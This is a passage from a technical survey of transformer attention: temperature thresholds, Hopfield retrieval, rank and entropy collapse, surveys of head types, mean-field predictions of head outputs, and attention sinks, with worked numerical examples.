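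This result is consistent with the log n rule. The top token's lead, as defined above, must still reach log n, but random scores produce that lead with a standard deviation of order √(log n) because the highest of many random scores is far from the mean. The highest of n normal scores with standard deviation s lies about s√(2 log n) above the mean, and the logarithm of the average exponentiated score lies s²/2 above it. The lead is the difference between the two, which equals log n when s = √(2 log n).

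Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, cover all these cases with one formula. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score lies within t of the top score, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is

Λ = max over t > 0 of log N(t) / t

They prove that, as n grows, a multiplier far below Λ leaves the top two tokens with nearly equal weights, while one far above Λ drives the row's entropy to zero. With equal competitors at a distance m, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = m, so Λ = log n / m. Unmultiplied scores have a multiplier of 1, so they are at the threshold when m = log n, as before. In the row with nine close competitors, Λ is the larger of log 10 / 1 = 2.3 and log 10,000 / 12 = 0.8, so the close competitors set it. A multiplier of 5 would raise the top token's weight from 0.23 to 0.94.

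So no single power of log n is right for every model. When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts beyond its training length, it predicted best with multipliers that grew roughly as (log n)² to (log n)^2.5. In a small GPT-2-style model that learned a multiplier for each position, the multipliers grew as log n to a power between 0.4 and 0.5. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also finds that the critical multiplier depends on how the keys closest to the query are distributed, not on global features of the context.

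### One token, a group, or everything

Between attending to one token and attending to all of them lies the case of the ten leading tokens. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, give a theory with all three outcomes. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from an imperfect cue. Their version stores vectors x_1 to x_N and updates a cue ξ by

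ξ_new = Σ_j p_j x_j, with p = softmax(β x_1·ξ, …, β x_N·ξ)

If the stored patterns are keys, the cue is a query and β is 1/√d_k, then the p_j are attention weights. Multiplying the result of the update by a value matrix completes the attention computation. Repeating the update lowers an energy function until the cue settles near a single pattern, the average of a group of similar patterns (a "metastable state"), or the average of all patterns.

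The outcome depends on how well separated the patterns are. The separation of pattern i is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern:

Δ_i = x_i·x_i − max_{j≠i} x_i·x_j

A small example with 100 keys of equal length shows all three outcomes. We start each time with a query identical to key 1.

- Suppose that β times a key's dot product with itself is 10, that key 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with key 1, and that all other pairs are perpendicular. Key 1 gets a weight of 0.99 on the first update and keeps it.
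- Now raise the similarity of keys 1 and 2 to 0.9. The first update gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and further updates bring them to almost exactly half each. The other 98 keys together get less than 1%.
- Finally, make all the keys perpendicular but shorter, so that the scaled dot product of a key with itself is 3. Key 1 gets 0.17 on the first update and 0.016 on the second, and the weights approach 0.01 for every key.

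The last case shows that separation depends on length as well as direction, since perpendicular keys are as different in direction as unrelated vectors can be. For a query close enough to pattern i, Ramsauer and colleagues bound the distance between the updated query and the pattern by 2e(N − 1)M exp(−βΔ_i), where M is the length of the longest pattern. The bound is smaller than M only if βΔ_i is greater than about log(N − 1) + 1.7, a threshold with the familiar logarithmic form. This condition is sufficient for retrieval, so patterns with less separation may also be retrievable.

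A head in a transformer differs from this network in two ways. First, it performs only one update, so a row of attention weights shows the first step towards a fixed point. In the example with two similar keys, the weights of 0.73 and 0.27 make the head look like a fairly good selector, although the fixed point is an even average of the two. The head matches the network most closely when the patterns are well separated, because the network then retrieves a pattern in a single update. Second, a head computes queries and keys with different matrices, so a query need not resemble any key, and the separation of the keys alone doesn't determine the row. Ramsauer and colleagues nevertheless used the three outcomes to classify the heads of BERT.

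The theory's main contribution to the usual reading of attention is the group average. A row that concentrates its weight on ten similar tokens out of 10,000 is averaging, but those tokens may be ten instances of the same thing, and the output can then carry a feature as specific as one from a single token.

### From one row to the whole matrix

So far we have considered each row separately, but the rank of an attention matrix depends on how its rows relate to each other, as the four-token matrices showed. In *Scatterbrain*, Chen, Dao and colleagues (2021) studied when two common approximations of the whole matrix work, in order to make attention more efficient to compute. A sparse approximation keeps a small number of entries and sets the rest to zero, and a low-rank approximation replaces the matrix with the product of two thin matrices.

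The theorem concerns n tokens in many small clusters, where the number of clusters grows in proportion to n and the cluster centres point in random directions. Queries and keys are the same vectors, so a token's score is high with members of its own cluster and near zero with all other tokens. The matrix being approximated has entries exp(β q_i·q_j), without the softmax's division by the row total. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries.

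If β is much smaller than log n / log d, where d is the number of entries in a token vector, attention is diffuse. A matrix whose rank grows more slowly than any fixed power of n then approximates the attention matrix well, but a sparse matrix doesn't, because nearly all of the n² entries matter. If β is a large enough multiple of log n, the entries within clusters dominate. A sparse matrix with a number of nonzero entries proportional to n is then a good approximation, while a low-rank matrix fails unless its rank is close to n. In a band just below and around log n, neither a sparse nor a low-rank matrix works alone, but the sum of the two does. The sparse part captures attention within clusters, and the low-rank part captures the diffuse background.

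Chen, Dao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a four-layer transformer trained to classify film reviews. Sparse approximations had lower error than low-rank ones when the attention matrix had low entropy, and higher error when it had high entropy. At intermediate entropies, the best combination of the two cut the error by up to 95%.

The theorem links sharp attention to high rank only for tokens in many separate clusters, where sharp rows necessarily attend to different tokens. When every row attends only to the first token, the attention matrix is as sparse as possible but has rank 1. Inferring low rank from even attention is safer, because without a causal mask, rows that are all nearly even are nearly identical.

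### Selecting rows plus one shared average

Li and Yao derive a count of directions. In their model, row i of the score matrix has a score s_i ≥ 0 at position i and zeros elsewhere, so the weight at position i is e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i} + n − 1), the same formula as at the start of this section. They assume that k of the scores s_i are above log n by a growing margin and the rest are below it by a growing margin.

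Without a mask, each of the k high-scoring rows ends up selecting its own token. Every other row approaches the same uniform average, with weight 1/n on each token. The selecting rows contribute k independent directions, and the averaging rows together contribute only one. If k is small relative to n, the matrix has k + 1 singular values close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

With three selecting rows, the stable rank should therefore approach 4. For perfectly sharp selecting rows and perfectly even averaging rows, it is 3.4 at 100 tokens and 3.9 at 10,000. It falls short of 4 because the even average overlaps slightly with the three selected tokens.

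The spectral effective rank needs stricter conditions because it gives more weight to small singular values. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and each row has a score of 1 at its own position and 0 elsewhere. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.0027 and every other token 0.0010, so attention is close to even and no row selects. The stable rank is 1.003, but the spectral effective rank is about 151, because 999 singular values of 0.0017 add up to more than the single large one. Li and Yao prove that in this example, as the number of tokens n increases, the spectral effective rank grows as a power of n while the stable rank tends to 1. The stable rank is the better guide here for counting separate ways of reading a text.

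With a causal mask, the averaging rows no longer merge into one direction. For a fixed k and bounded scores in the averaging rows, the stable rank grows in proportion to log n. In the simplest case, masked even attention, the squared singular values add up to about log n and the largest singular value approaches 2, so the stable rank approaches (log n)/4. This growth is slow, since log n is only 13.8 for a million tokens, but it means that subtracting 1 from the stable rank in a causal model doesn't give the number of selecting rows.

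The model makes strong simplifications. Each selecting row selects its own token, so no two share a target, and with a mask the selecting rows are also the first k positions. To connect the model to real heads, Li and Yao set the scores s_i equal to the singular values of the head's actual score matrix. They point out that this step can fail even in simple cases. If every entry of a score matrix is (2 log n)/n, its only nonzero singular value is 2 log n, so the model predicts one selecting row and a rank near 2. But all the scores in each row are equal, so attention is perfectly even and the rank is 1. The softmax depends on which tokens have the higher scores, and the singular values don't capture this.

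Tests on trained models give a mixed result. Li and Yao compared the singular values of each GPT-2 head's attention matrix on 12 Wikipedia texts with those the theoretical model predicts. The median average difference fell from 0.30 at 64 tokens to 0.09 at 1,024. In a vision transformer with 577 tokens per image, the median for each layer was between 0.04 and 0.10. But this comparison weights all singular values equally, and most are small in long texts, so it is a weak test of the predictions for the few large ones.

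| GPT-2 attention matrices, 1,024 tokens | Real heads | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Median stable rank | 1.18 | 27.5 |
| Median spectral effective rank | 314 | 95 |

The model correctly predicts that most singular values are small, but it predicts far too many strong directions and too few weak ones. Its predicted number of distinct readings is off by a factor of more than 20.

The median stable rank of the real GPT-2 heads is 1.18. If each position instead averaged evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, a head would have a stable rank of at least 1.9 over 1,024 tokens, because its squared singular values would add up to 7.5 and the largest would be at most 4. The typical GPT-2 head is closer to rank 1 than this, so its positions must be putting much of their weight on the same tokens, as they would if most of them attended to the first token.

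### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Both extremes are said to damage models. In rank collapse, the vectors at different positions become identical, so information about which token was where is lost. *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024) credits Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas with proving in 2021 that a stack of attention layers without perceptrons or skip connections drives any input towards this state. Skip connections give ordinary transformers some protection by adding each layer's output to the residual stream.

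Rank collapse can also begin within a single layer. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) studied unmasked attention with random weights and perpendicular input tokens. As the number of tokens n grows, the largest singular value of the attention matrix stays near 1 and all the others shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They call this "rank collapse in width". The large singular value comes from the uniform average that all rows share, so they removed that average by subtracting 1/n from every weight. The stable rank of the matrix of dot products between output vectors then grows in proportion to n instead of falling to 1.

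Entropy collapse concerns the rows of the attention matrix. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues (2023), which Bao and colleagues summarise, training tended to stall when the average attention entropy became very low. Rank collapse and entropy collapse seem to need opposite remedies, since sharper attention should help against the first and more even attention against the second.

For a model before training, *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* connects the two in one formula. Let ρ be the average cosine similarity between tokens before an attention layer, and let Y be the average over rows of the summed squared weights, which is near 0 for spread rows and 1 for perfectly sharp ones. For very long texts, the similarity after the layer, without a skip connection, is

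ρ_new = ρ / ((1 − ρ)Y + ρ)

If the similarity starts at ρ = 0.5, spread rows (Y = 0) raise it to 1, which is full rank collapse. Rows with Y = 0.5 raise it to 0.67, and perfectly sharp rows (Y = 1) leave it at 0.5. The same threshold of order √(log n) separates the two failures. Below it, Y tends to 0, and above it, Y rises towards 1 as the scores grow.

In this theory, therefore, adjusting attention alone cannot prevent collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt find that a deep model trains well if its initial attention scores are small, so that attention starts out diffuse, and its skip connections are strong enough to keep the tokens distinct. They tested this on a 60-layer BERT-style model, which failed to learn when initialized in either collapsed state.

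The formula relies on different positions selecting different tokens, as they do when scores are random. Sharp rows preserve the differences between tokens only when the selections differ. If all the rows select the same token, their entropy is 0 and their outputs are identical, so entropy and rank collapse together.

Bao and colleagues look for a way to avoid both collapses within the attention head. They consider the eigenvalues of W, the head's query-key matrix W_QK multiplied by a matrix describing how the token vectors vary. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) According to the earlier theory, rank collapse slows down when W_QK is large, and a large sum of eigenvalues guarantees a large W_QK. But a lower bound on attention entropy falls towards 0 when the most that W_QK stretches any vector becomes too great, and a small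 sum of squared eigenvalues limits that stretch.

These two requirements are compatible because, for a given sum, eigenvalues have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0) both add up to 2, but their squares add up to 2 and 4. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend eigenvalues with a nonzero average and a small variance. If W_QK is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are equal, it is a multiple of the identity, and the head scores tokens in proportion to the dot product of their vectors.

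In a test on Wikipedia text, a one-layer, one-head model was trained with a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues in this direction. When the part of the penalty that holds the eigenvalue sum at a fixed value was stronger, the eigenvalues were smaller in scale, attention entropy was higher and the model's predictions were better.

The argument shows only that two bounds can improve together, which doesn't guarantee that the quantities themselves do. Its account of where attention goes assumes that the tokens follow a random walk, and most of the analysis covers a single layer. Bao and colleagues also say that attention becomes more "localized" under these conditions, meaning that only tokens in certain positions are likely to influence training through the query and key weights. The term doesn't imply lower entropy, and in their experiment localization went along with higher entropy.

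Preventing entropy collapse need not cause rank collapse, or vice versa, because entropy describes single rows and rank describes how rows differ. Consider 512 tokens in 64 groups of eight, without a mask, where each token spreads its weight evenly over its own group. Every row has an effective token count of 8, so entropy has not collapsed. The matrix has 64 singular values equal to 1 and the rest 0, so its rank is 64 by every definition and has not collapsed either.

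If all eight tokens in each group instead attend to the same member of the group, the effective token count falls from 8 to 1, and the head changes from averaging to selecting. The rank is still 64 because each of the 64 groups still reads something different. Li and Yao's k + 1 is also a count of different readings, with one direction for each separate selection and one for the shared average. The theorems therefore support using the rank of an attention matrix to estimate how many distinct ways of reading a head uses across positions, with an extra allowance in causal models for averages over different stretches of text. We have to look at the individual rows to find out whether any of those readings is sharp.

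## Surveys of attention patterns across the heads of trained models

In theory, a head can select one token, average over a small group or average over the whole text. To find out what trained heads do, researchers run a model on a collection of texts, score every head and look for regularities.

Clark and colleagues did one of the first of these surveys in 2019. They recorded the attention of BERT's heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and computed each head's average attention entropy. They interpreted the broad heads as bags of vectors. This interpretation is natural for the lower layers, where most of these heads are, because the vector at each position there still holds mostly information about its own token. Averaging these vectors is therefore close to averaging word meanings.

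If no token gets more than 10% of a head's attention weight, the effective token count is at least 10, but this doesn't show that the head averages over the whole context. In a passage of 128 tokens, a head that averages over all of them meets this condition, and so does a head that splits its weight equally among ten related tokens and ignores the other 118.

The case that broad attention summarizes the input is stronger for one position in BERT's last layer. Every input begins with a marker token, and during training the model uses the marker's final vector to judge whether two passages belong together. Information from the whole input is clearly useful for that judgment, and Clark and colleagues found that attention from the marker in the last layer is very broad.

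### Broad heads that pick out relevant tokens

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared sharp and broad heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They computed the normalised entropy of only the last token's row of attention weights, then selected the heads with consistently low or consistently high entropy across 11 tasks.

In the survey, the low-entropy heads mostly acted as attention sinks or attended to nearby tokens. The high-entropy heads spread their weight unevenly over tokens throughout the text, and the tokens they favoured included evidence that the model needed for its reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of the usual reading, in which low-entropy heads find specific evidence and high-entropy heads summarise the context.

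For example, suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. One head gives 0.90 of its weight to the first token and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the ten most recent tokens, so its normalised entropy is 0.08. A second head divides its weight evenly among 30 relevant words. Its normalised entropy is much higher, at 0.49, even though it gives no weight to the other 97% of the text. The second head is averaging over a group, and the theory of Hopfield networks suggested that such an average can carry a specific feature if the members of the group have something in common.

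The entropy would still be 0.49 if the 30 words were irrelevant, so other evidence is needed to show that they are relevant. Chen and colleagues relied largely on heat maps of example texts, which show that some broad heads select relevant tokens but not how many do. They also compared only heads from the two ends of the range, leaving out those in between. They used only the last row, so a head that averages there could still select single tokens at other positions.

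### Most heads fall between the extremes

A survey of a recurrent transformer gives an idea of how many heads fall between selecting a token and averaging over context. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026) built a language model that applies the same five layers six times in a row, with one ordinary layer before them and five after. The five shared layers have 100 heads, which they sorted into classes. Entropies here are not normalised.

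| Class | Criterion | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Entropy below 1.0, or about 2.7 tokens | 2 |
| Previous-token | More than 0.35 of the weight on the preceding token | 3 |
| Self-attending | More than 0.35 of the weight on the current token | 2 |
| Broad | Entropy above 4.0, or about 55 tokens | 7 |
| General | None of the above | 86 |

The exact counts are uncertain. Hegazy and colleagues, summarizing the same analysis, give 14 previous-token heads, 8 broad heads and 11 self-attending heads. Even with those counts, about two thirds of the heads would fit none of the three types.

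The classes also overlap. The clearest specialist has an entropy of 0.30 and puts 0.88 of its weight on the preceding token, so it counts as both a sharp head and a previous-token head. A head can count as a previous-token head even if most of its weight goes elsewhere, because the threshold is only 0.35.

The "general" class holds the heads that fit no other class, so it doesn't describe a behaviour. The average entropy over all 100 heads was 3.0 on the first pass through the shared layers, which corresponds to about 20 tokens. A head with this average might attend to about 20 tokens at every position, or it might select at some positions and average widely at others.

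Even a head that researchers describe as focused can attend to a large share of its input. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) trained image models whose heads attend to square patches of an image instead of words. They added two terms to the objective of DINOv2, a standard training method. The first rewarded the model when the heads most active in a region produced an output that matched a crop of that region. The second did the same for everything outside the region, using an image with the region masked out.

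They then measured entropy in two ways for the 16 heads of the last layer, on a scale where perfectly even attention scores 1. The first measure is the average of the individual heads' entropies, and the second is the entropy of the heads' average attention. Each image has 196 patches, so we can convert the scores into effective numbers of patches.

| Training | Separate heads | Heads averaged first | Ratio of patch counts |
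|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 (106 patches) | 0.927 (133 patches) | 1.3 |
| DINOv2 with focusing terms | 0.749 (52 patches) | 0.917 (126 patches) | 2.4 |

The ratio in the last column would be 1 if all the heads attended to the same patches in the same proportions, and 16 if they attended to completely separate regions. The focusing terms therefore made the heads sharper and more different from one another. But a typical head in the focused model still attends to about a quarter of the image, and the heads overlap considerably.

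If Nozawa and colleagues had measured attention only after averaging the heads, they would have seen almost no change, even though the number of patches per head had halved. The low entropy per head also came from the special training, so it isn't evidence that heads become focused on their own. With standard training, the heads in the last layer were broad and fairly similar.

### Whether a head's entropy is a fixed property

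A survey gives each head one score or class, which is useful only if the head behaves similarly on other inputs. The recurrent transformer is a convenient test of this because each head runs six times with the same weights on changing vectors. Hegazy and colleagues found that each head stayed sharp or broad through all six passes, although the average entropy fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.8 by the fourth pass.

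Chen and colleagues found that models with the same number of layers and heads had very similar patterns of entropy across their heads, even when the models differed in size. They therefore treat entropy as a stable attribute of the architecture.

Research on long texts seems to contradict this. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They divided each text into segments and computed an entropy for every head in each segment. They called a head "rigid" on a text if its entropy was at or below 0.00001 in every segment, and "dynamic" otherwise. The same head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so they concluded that heads can't be sorted into these types in advance.

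The two results are compatible because they concern different statistics. Xu and colleagues classify a head by its highest entropy on a text, so one segment with broad attention is enough to make it dynamic. Suppose a head has an entropy of 0 in 49 segments and 1 in the fiftieth. Its average is 0.02, which would make it one of the sharpest heads in most surveys, but it counts as dynamic. A head's average can therefore be stable from text to text even if its class changes.

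The threshold is also very strict. A row of weights has an entropy below 0.00001 only if all the tokens except one together receive less than a millionth of the weight. By comparison, a sharp head in the recurrent transformer could attend to more than two tokens on average.

However, a rigid head doesn't necessarily select a single token, because Xu and colleagues compute entropy over stretches of text. They summarise each stretch by the largest and smallest value of every entry in its queries and keys, then compute attention between these composite vectors. Using the real attention weights would take too long on the texts they have in mind, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Near-zero entropy therefore means that one stretch stands out. The composites can also have larger gaps between their scores than any real tokens do, which would make attention look sharper than it is.

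The classification is meant to save computation. Rigid heads attend to a fixed number of tokens, while the number for dynamic heads depends on how much their entropy changes from one segment to the next. Combined with compression of stored keys and values, this made Llama up to 2.39 times as fast on long texts. Its average score on a set of long-text tasks fell only from 48.9 to 48.6. Entropy may therefore be useful for deciding where a model can save computation. But the tests compared the model with and without the whole attention-saving step, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from entropy.

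Attention entropy also changes during training. Chen and colleagues trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch and found that entropy generally fell. In the deeper layers, the heads' entropies diverged quickly and later moved closer together. In the shallower layers, they diverged slowly throughout training. A survey of a partly trained model could therefore find specialised heads in different places than a survey of the fully trained model.

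### Predicting a head's output from token types

None of these scores measures whether a head's output depends on the particular text. A sharp head might apply the same rule to every sentence or follow a pattern that occurs only in the current one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) separates these cases by comparing each head with its own average behaviour.

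Their method uses token types. A type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October", and every occurrence of the word in a text is a token of that type. For each head, they ran the model on about two million tokens of web text and computed two averages:

- W_st is the average weight that a token of type s gives to type t in texts where t is present.
- μ_t is the average of what the head would copy from a token of type t, which is W_OV x_j averaged over all the tokens j of that type.

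These averages give a prediction for any new text. Suppose the current token has type s. Each type t in the text gets the predicted weight

â_t = W_st / Σ_u W_su

where the sum runs over the types in the text. The predicted output is

ô = Σ_t â_t μ_t

For example, if a text contains three types that occur once each, with averages W_st of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, their predicted weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A longer formula covers repeated types. The prediction depends on which types are present but not on their order. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation because it replaces individual interactions with their average.

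The difference between the prediction and the head's real output o is the mean-field deviation:

deviation = 1 − cos(o, ô)

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. A deviation can arise because the head attends to different tokens than it does on average, or because the tokens it attends to carry information from the surrounding text that is missing from their type's average. Adler and colleagues show that the difference between o and ô is exactly the sum of these two effects.

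For the 1,000 most frequent types, which cover about two thirds of the text, averages over types predicted the average output of each attention layer in five models. With the part shared by all types removed, the average cosine similarity between prediction and measurement was between 0.78 and 0.87.

They also carried the predictions forward through all the layers of GPT-2, starting from the word vectors alone. The predicted average vector for each type had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the actual one. Passing each type through the model without any context gave 0.80, and replacing attention with counts of which words occur near each other gave 0.83. Much of a word's average vector therefore doesn't depend on context, but the attention averages add information.

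Very early in training, averages capture nearly everything the heads contribute to a model's predictions. Adler and colleagues tested three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. For frequent types, they replaced every head's output with the output predicted from the averages. Up to about step 100, this left the models' prediction error almost unchanged, although the error had already fallen by more than three nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). From step 128 onwards, the replacement increased the error by a growing amount, with a sharp rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form.

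A head's attention weights varied across types by a factor of about 1.5 at the start of training and by a factor of more than 20 by the end.

In the fully trained GPT-2, the average deviation was higher on prompts that the model can complete only by using the context. It was 0.46 on repeated random sequences and 0.37 on prompts with several worked examples, compared with 0.29 on ordinary text. It was also 0.29 on random tokens with nothing to copy, where the context doesn't help. Attention still differs from the average there because random text contains unusual combinations of words. A high deviation therefore indicates unusual processing, which may or may not be useful.

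### Sharp heads at both ends of a ranking

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by a slightly different score. For each type of current token, they averaged the head's real output and its predicted output over all texts. They then computed the deviation between the two averages, again after removing the part shared by all types. The order of these steps explains much of the ranking.

A previous-token head at the word "of" attends to the word just before it. If that word is "out" half the time and "one" the other half, and both words always occur somewhere earlier in the text, then the averages W_st for "out" and "one" are both 0.5. The formula therefore predicts an even mixture of their value vectors for every text, although the head attends to only one of the two words in each. If the two value vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the deviation in each text is 0.29. Over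 many texts, the head attends to each word half the time, so its average output equals the predicted mixture and the deviation of the averages is 0.

A previous-token head can therefore score low even though it always selects a single token. Over a large set of texts, its behaviour reduces to statistics about which words tend to come before which.

An induction head at "of" attends to the token that followed the previous "of" in the text. Which token this is depends on a pattern in the text, and Adler and colleagues attribute these heads' high scores mainly to this unusual attention. But differences in attention alone could cancel out over many texts, as they do for the previous-token head.

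After averaging, a link remains between where the head attends and what the vectors there contain. The head attends to a word only when that word followed an earlier "of", and a previous-token head may already have written this fact into the word's vector. The average vector for the word's type contains much less of this information, so the prediction consistently misses it.

The table shows how some of the heads ranked. L5H1, for example, means head 1 of layer 5, with both counted from 0.

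| Heads | Where they attend | Rank out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| L1H8, L1H3, L2H7 | Opening marker | 1, 3, 5 |
| L1H2 | Usually the previous token | 2 |
| L1H10 | Broadly across the text | 7 |
| L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 | Token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | 9, 15, 17 |
| L0H7, L1H0, L2H3, L2H5 | Previous token | Near the bottom |
| L0H1, L0H2, L0H10, L3H0 | The current token itself | Near the bottom |

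Sharp heads appear at both ends of the ranking, and a broad head comes seventh. L1H2 ranks second, although it usually attends to the previous token, as do four heads near the bottom. Its attention pattern alone would not have distinguished it from those heads. It differs from them in what it copies. The first five heads in the table's top three rows carry information about position in the text, and for each of them, 90 to 99% of the variation in output for a given type concerns position. Type can't predict this variation, because the same word can appear anywhere.

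Depth may also contribute to the contrast between previous-token and induction heads. The four low-ranked previous-token heads are in the first three layers, where vectors contain little information from other tokens, so their values stay close to the average for their type. The induction heads are in the sixth to eighth layers, where vectors contain much more context. The position heads show that an early head can still score highly, but the ranking doesn't compare previous-token and induction heads at the same depth.

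Adler and colleagues found more direct evidence for the connection with induction by tracking the smallest Pythia model during training. They compared each head's deviation score with the weight it put on the induction target in repeated random text. The two measures were unrelated up to step 256. Their rank correlation then rose to 0.37 at step 512, peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed, and declined as other heads developed their own ways of using context.

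A head that ranks low can still be important for using context. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which add information to each token about the one before it. Adler and colleagues suggest that, more generally, early heads apply the same simple rule at every position and later heads use the results to look things up. The first step has to be uniform because it runs before the model has computed what it will need to find. If they are right, attention can be concentrated in both steps of a lookup, even though only the heads that perform the second step rank high.

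### Entropy as a way to find heads

HeadVis, the browsing tool from Luger and colleagues, computes each head's attention entropy from its attention weights, along with scores for induction and previous-token attention. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the public interpretability website Neuronpedia had added the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Its users can list a model's top heads by induction score, previous-token score, self-attention or attention entropy.

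These searches start with unusual heads because heads at the extremes of a metric are often doing something interpretable, according to the HeadVis article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website. This is a sensible way to choose which heads to examine first, but what an extreme value suggests depends on the metric. The induction score measures attention weight on a particular target, so a high score already suggests what the head might be doing. Lin and Chanin used it to find an induction head among the 192 heads of a small Qwen model. Entropy has no target, so a search for the lowest values can return different kinds of sharp heads.

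If other models resemble the recurrent transformer, with its 86 general heads, a search at the extremes also leaves out most of their heads. Some of the heads that pick out relevant evidence may be in this middle range, because an attention row spread evenly over 30 words out of 1,000 has a normalised entropy of about one half.

HeadVis partly compensates for these problems by letting users look beyond a head's strongest examples. It sorts text samples into ten groups by how strongly the head responds, so users can check whether a behaviour holds across the whole range. It also skips the first position when finding a head's largest attention weights, because that position would often dominate as a sink.

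Another option is to trace entropy over the course of a model's step-by-step reasoning, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) do in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits* to identify interpretable heads. They single out heads that "retain uncertainty", so here too the sharpest heads are not necessarily the most interesting.

Surveys can establish regularities across many heads and texts, such as the stability of a head's average entropy or the tendency of induction heads to depart from type averages, but not what a head contributes to the model's answers. L6H2 has the fourth-highest deviation in GPT-2, yet Adler and colleagues could not determine what it does. To find out whether a head matters for a task, researchers need to change its output and measure the effect on the model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how this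 approach became a key method for establishing cause and effect in transformers.

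## Attention sinks: concentration on a token that adds little

Each row of a head's attention weights sums to 1, even when the text contains nothing the head can use. An induction head, for example, still has to put its weight somewhere when the current token has not occurred before. In most trained language models, the spare weight goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks", though Clark and colleagues had described something similar in BERT in 2019.

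*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. Sinks are often measured by the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports sink rates, at a threshold of 0.8, of 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73% for 70B and 78% for 405B.

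### Why softmax produces sinks

If the requirement that weights sum to 1 causes sinks, removing it should make them disappear. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this with 1-billion-parameter models. One used softmax, and the other passed each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, without dividing by the row total. The sink metric was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with sigmoid. Adding the division to sigmoid attention brought the sinks back.

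*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a task in which a head should act only at a trigger token. It proves that a softmax head with low error must have a strong sink at all the other positions. At those positions, a trained head put nearly all its weight on the first token. A head with ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of 0, solved the task about as well without a sink.

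In principle, a softmax head could also output zero by spreading its weight over values that cancel each other. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. In every run they tested, the head learned to use a sink with a value close to zero instead of cancelling values.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that training can produce such a sink through a feedback loop. When the model predicts the next token so well without a certain head that anything the head adds makes the prediction worse, training shifts the head's weight towards the token with the smallest value. The more weight this token receives, the more its value affects the output, so training shrinks the value further. The causal mask favours the first token because every position can attend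 to it.

Guo and colleagues saw both parts of this loop in OLMo-7B, whose training checkpoints are public. In layer 24, the combined attention weight on the first token and the full stop rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, and the value vectors of these tokens shrank well below those of other tokens.

Attention sinks can form on the first token even when it isn't a special marker. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with and without a marker fixed at the start of every text. The sink rate, now measured with a threshold of 0.3, was 91% with the marker and 65% without it. But a model trained with the marker depends on it. Removing the marker raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56 and eliminated the sinks.

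### Active and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds little. They showed that the same head can be active at some tokens and dormant at others, using a one-layer, one-head model trained on artificial sequences of characters. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. After other characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. The head learned the copying, and the model's perceptron learned the fixed probabilities. The head attended to the previous character at trigger characters, and everywhere else to the start marker, which had the smallest value vector.

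They found the same division in a real model. Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B attends to the first token throughout Wikipedia text, but not in code. Setting the head's output to zero clearly worsened predictions on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker has the smallest.

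The Gemma head's attention entropy is close to 0 in both of its modes. The attention weights show which token the head attends to, but we need the value vectors to see that it copies something in one mode and almost nothing in the other.

Researchers can also look for idle heads with measures other than first-token weight. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines a head as inactive if its output can be set to zero, and finds that different inactivity scores identify different heads.

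### How a sink changes entropy and rank

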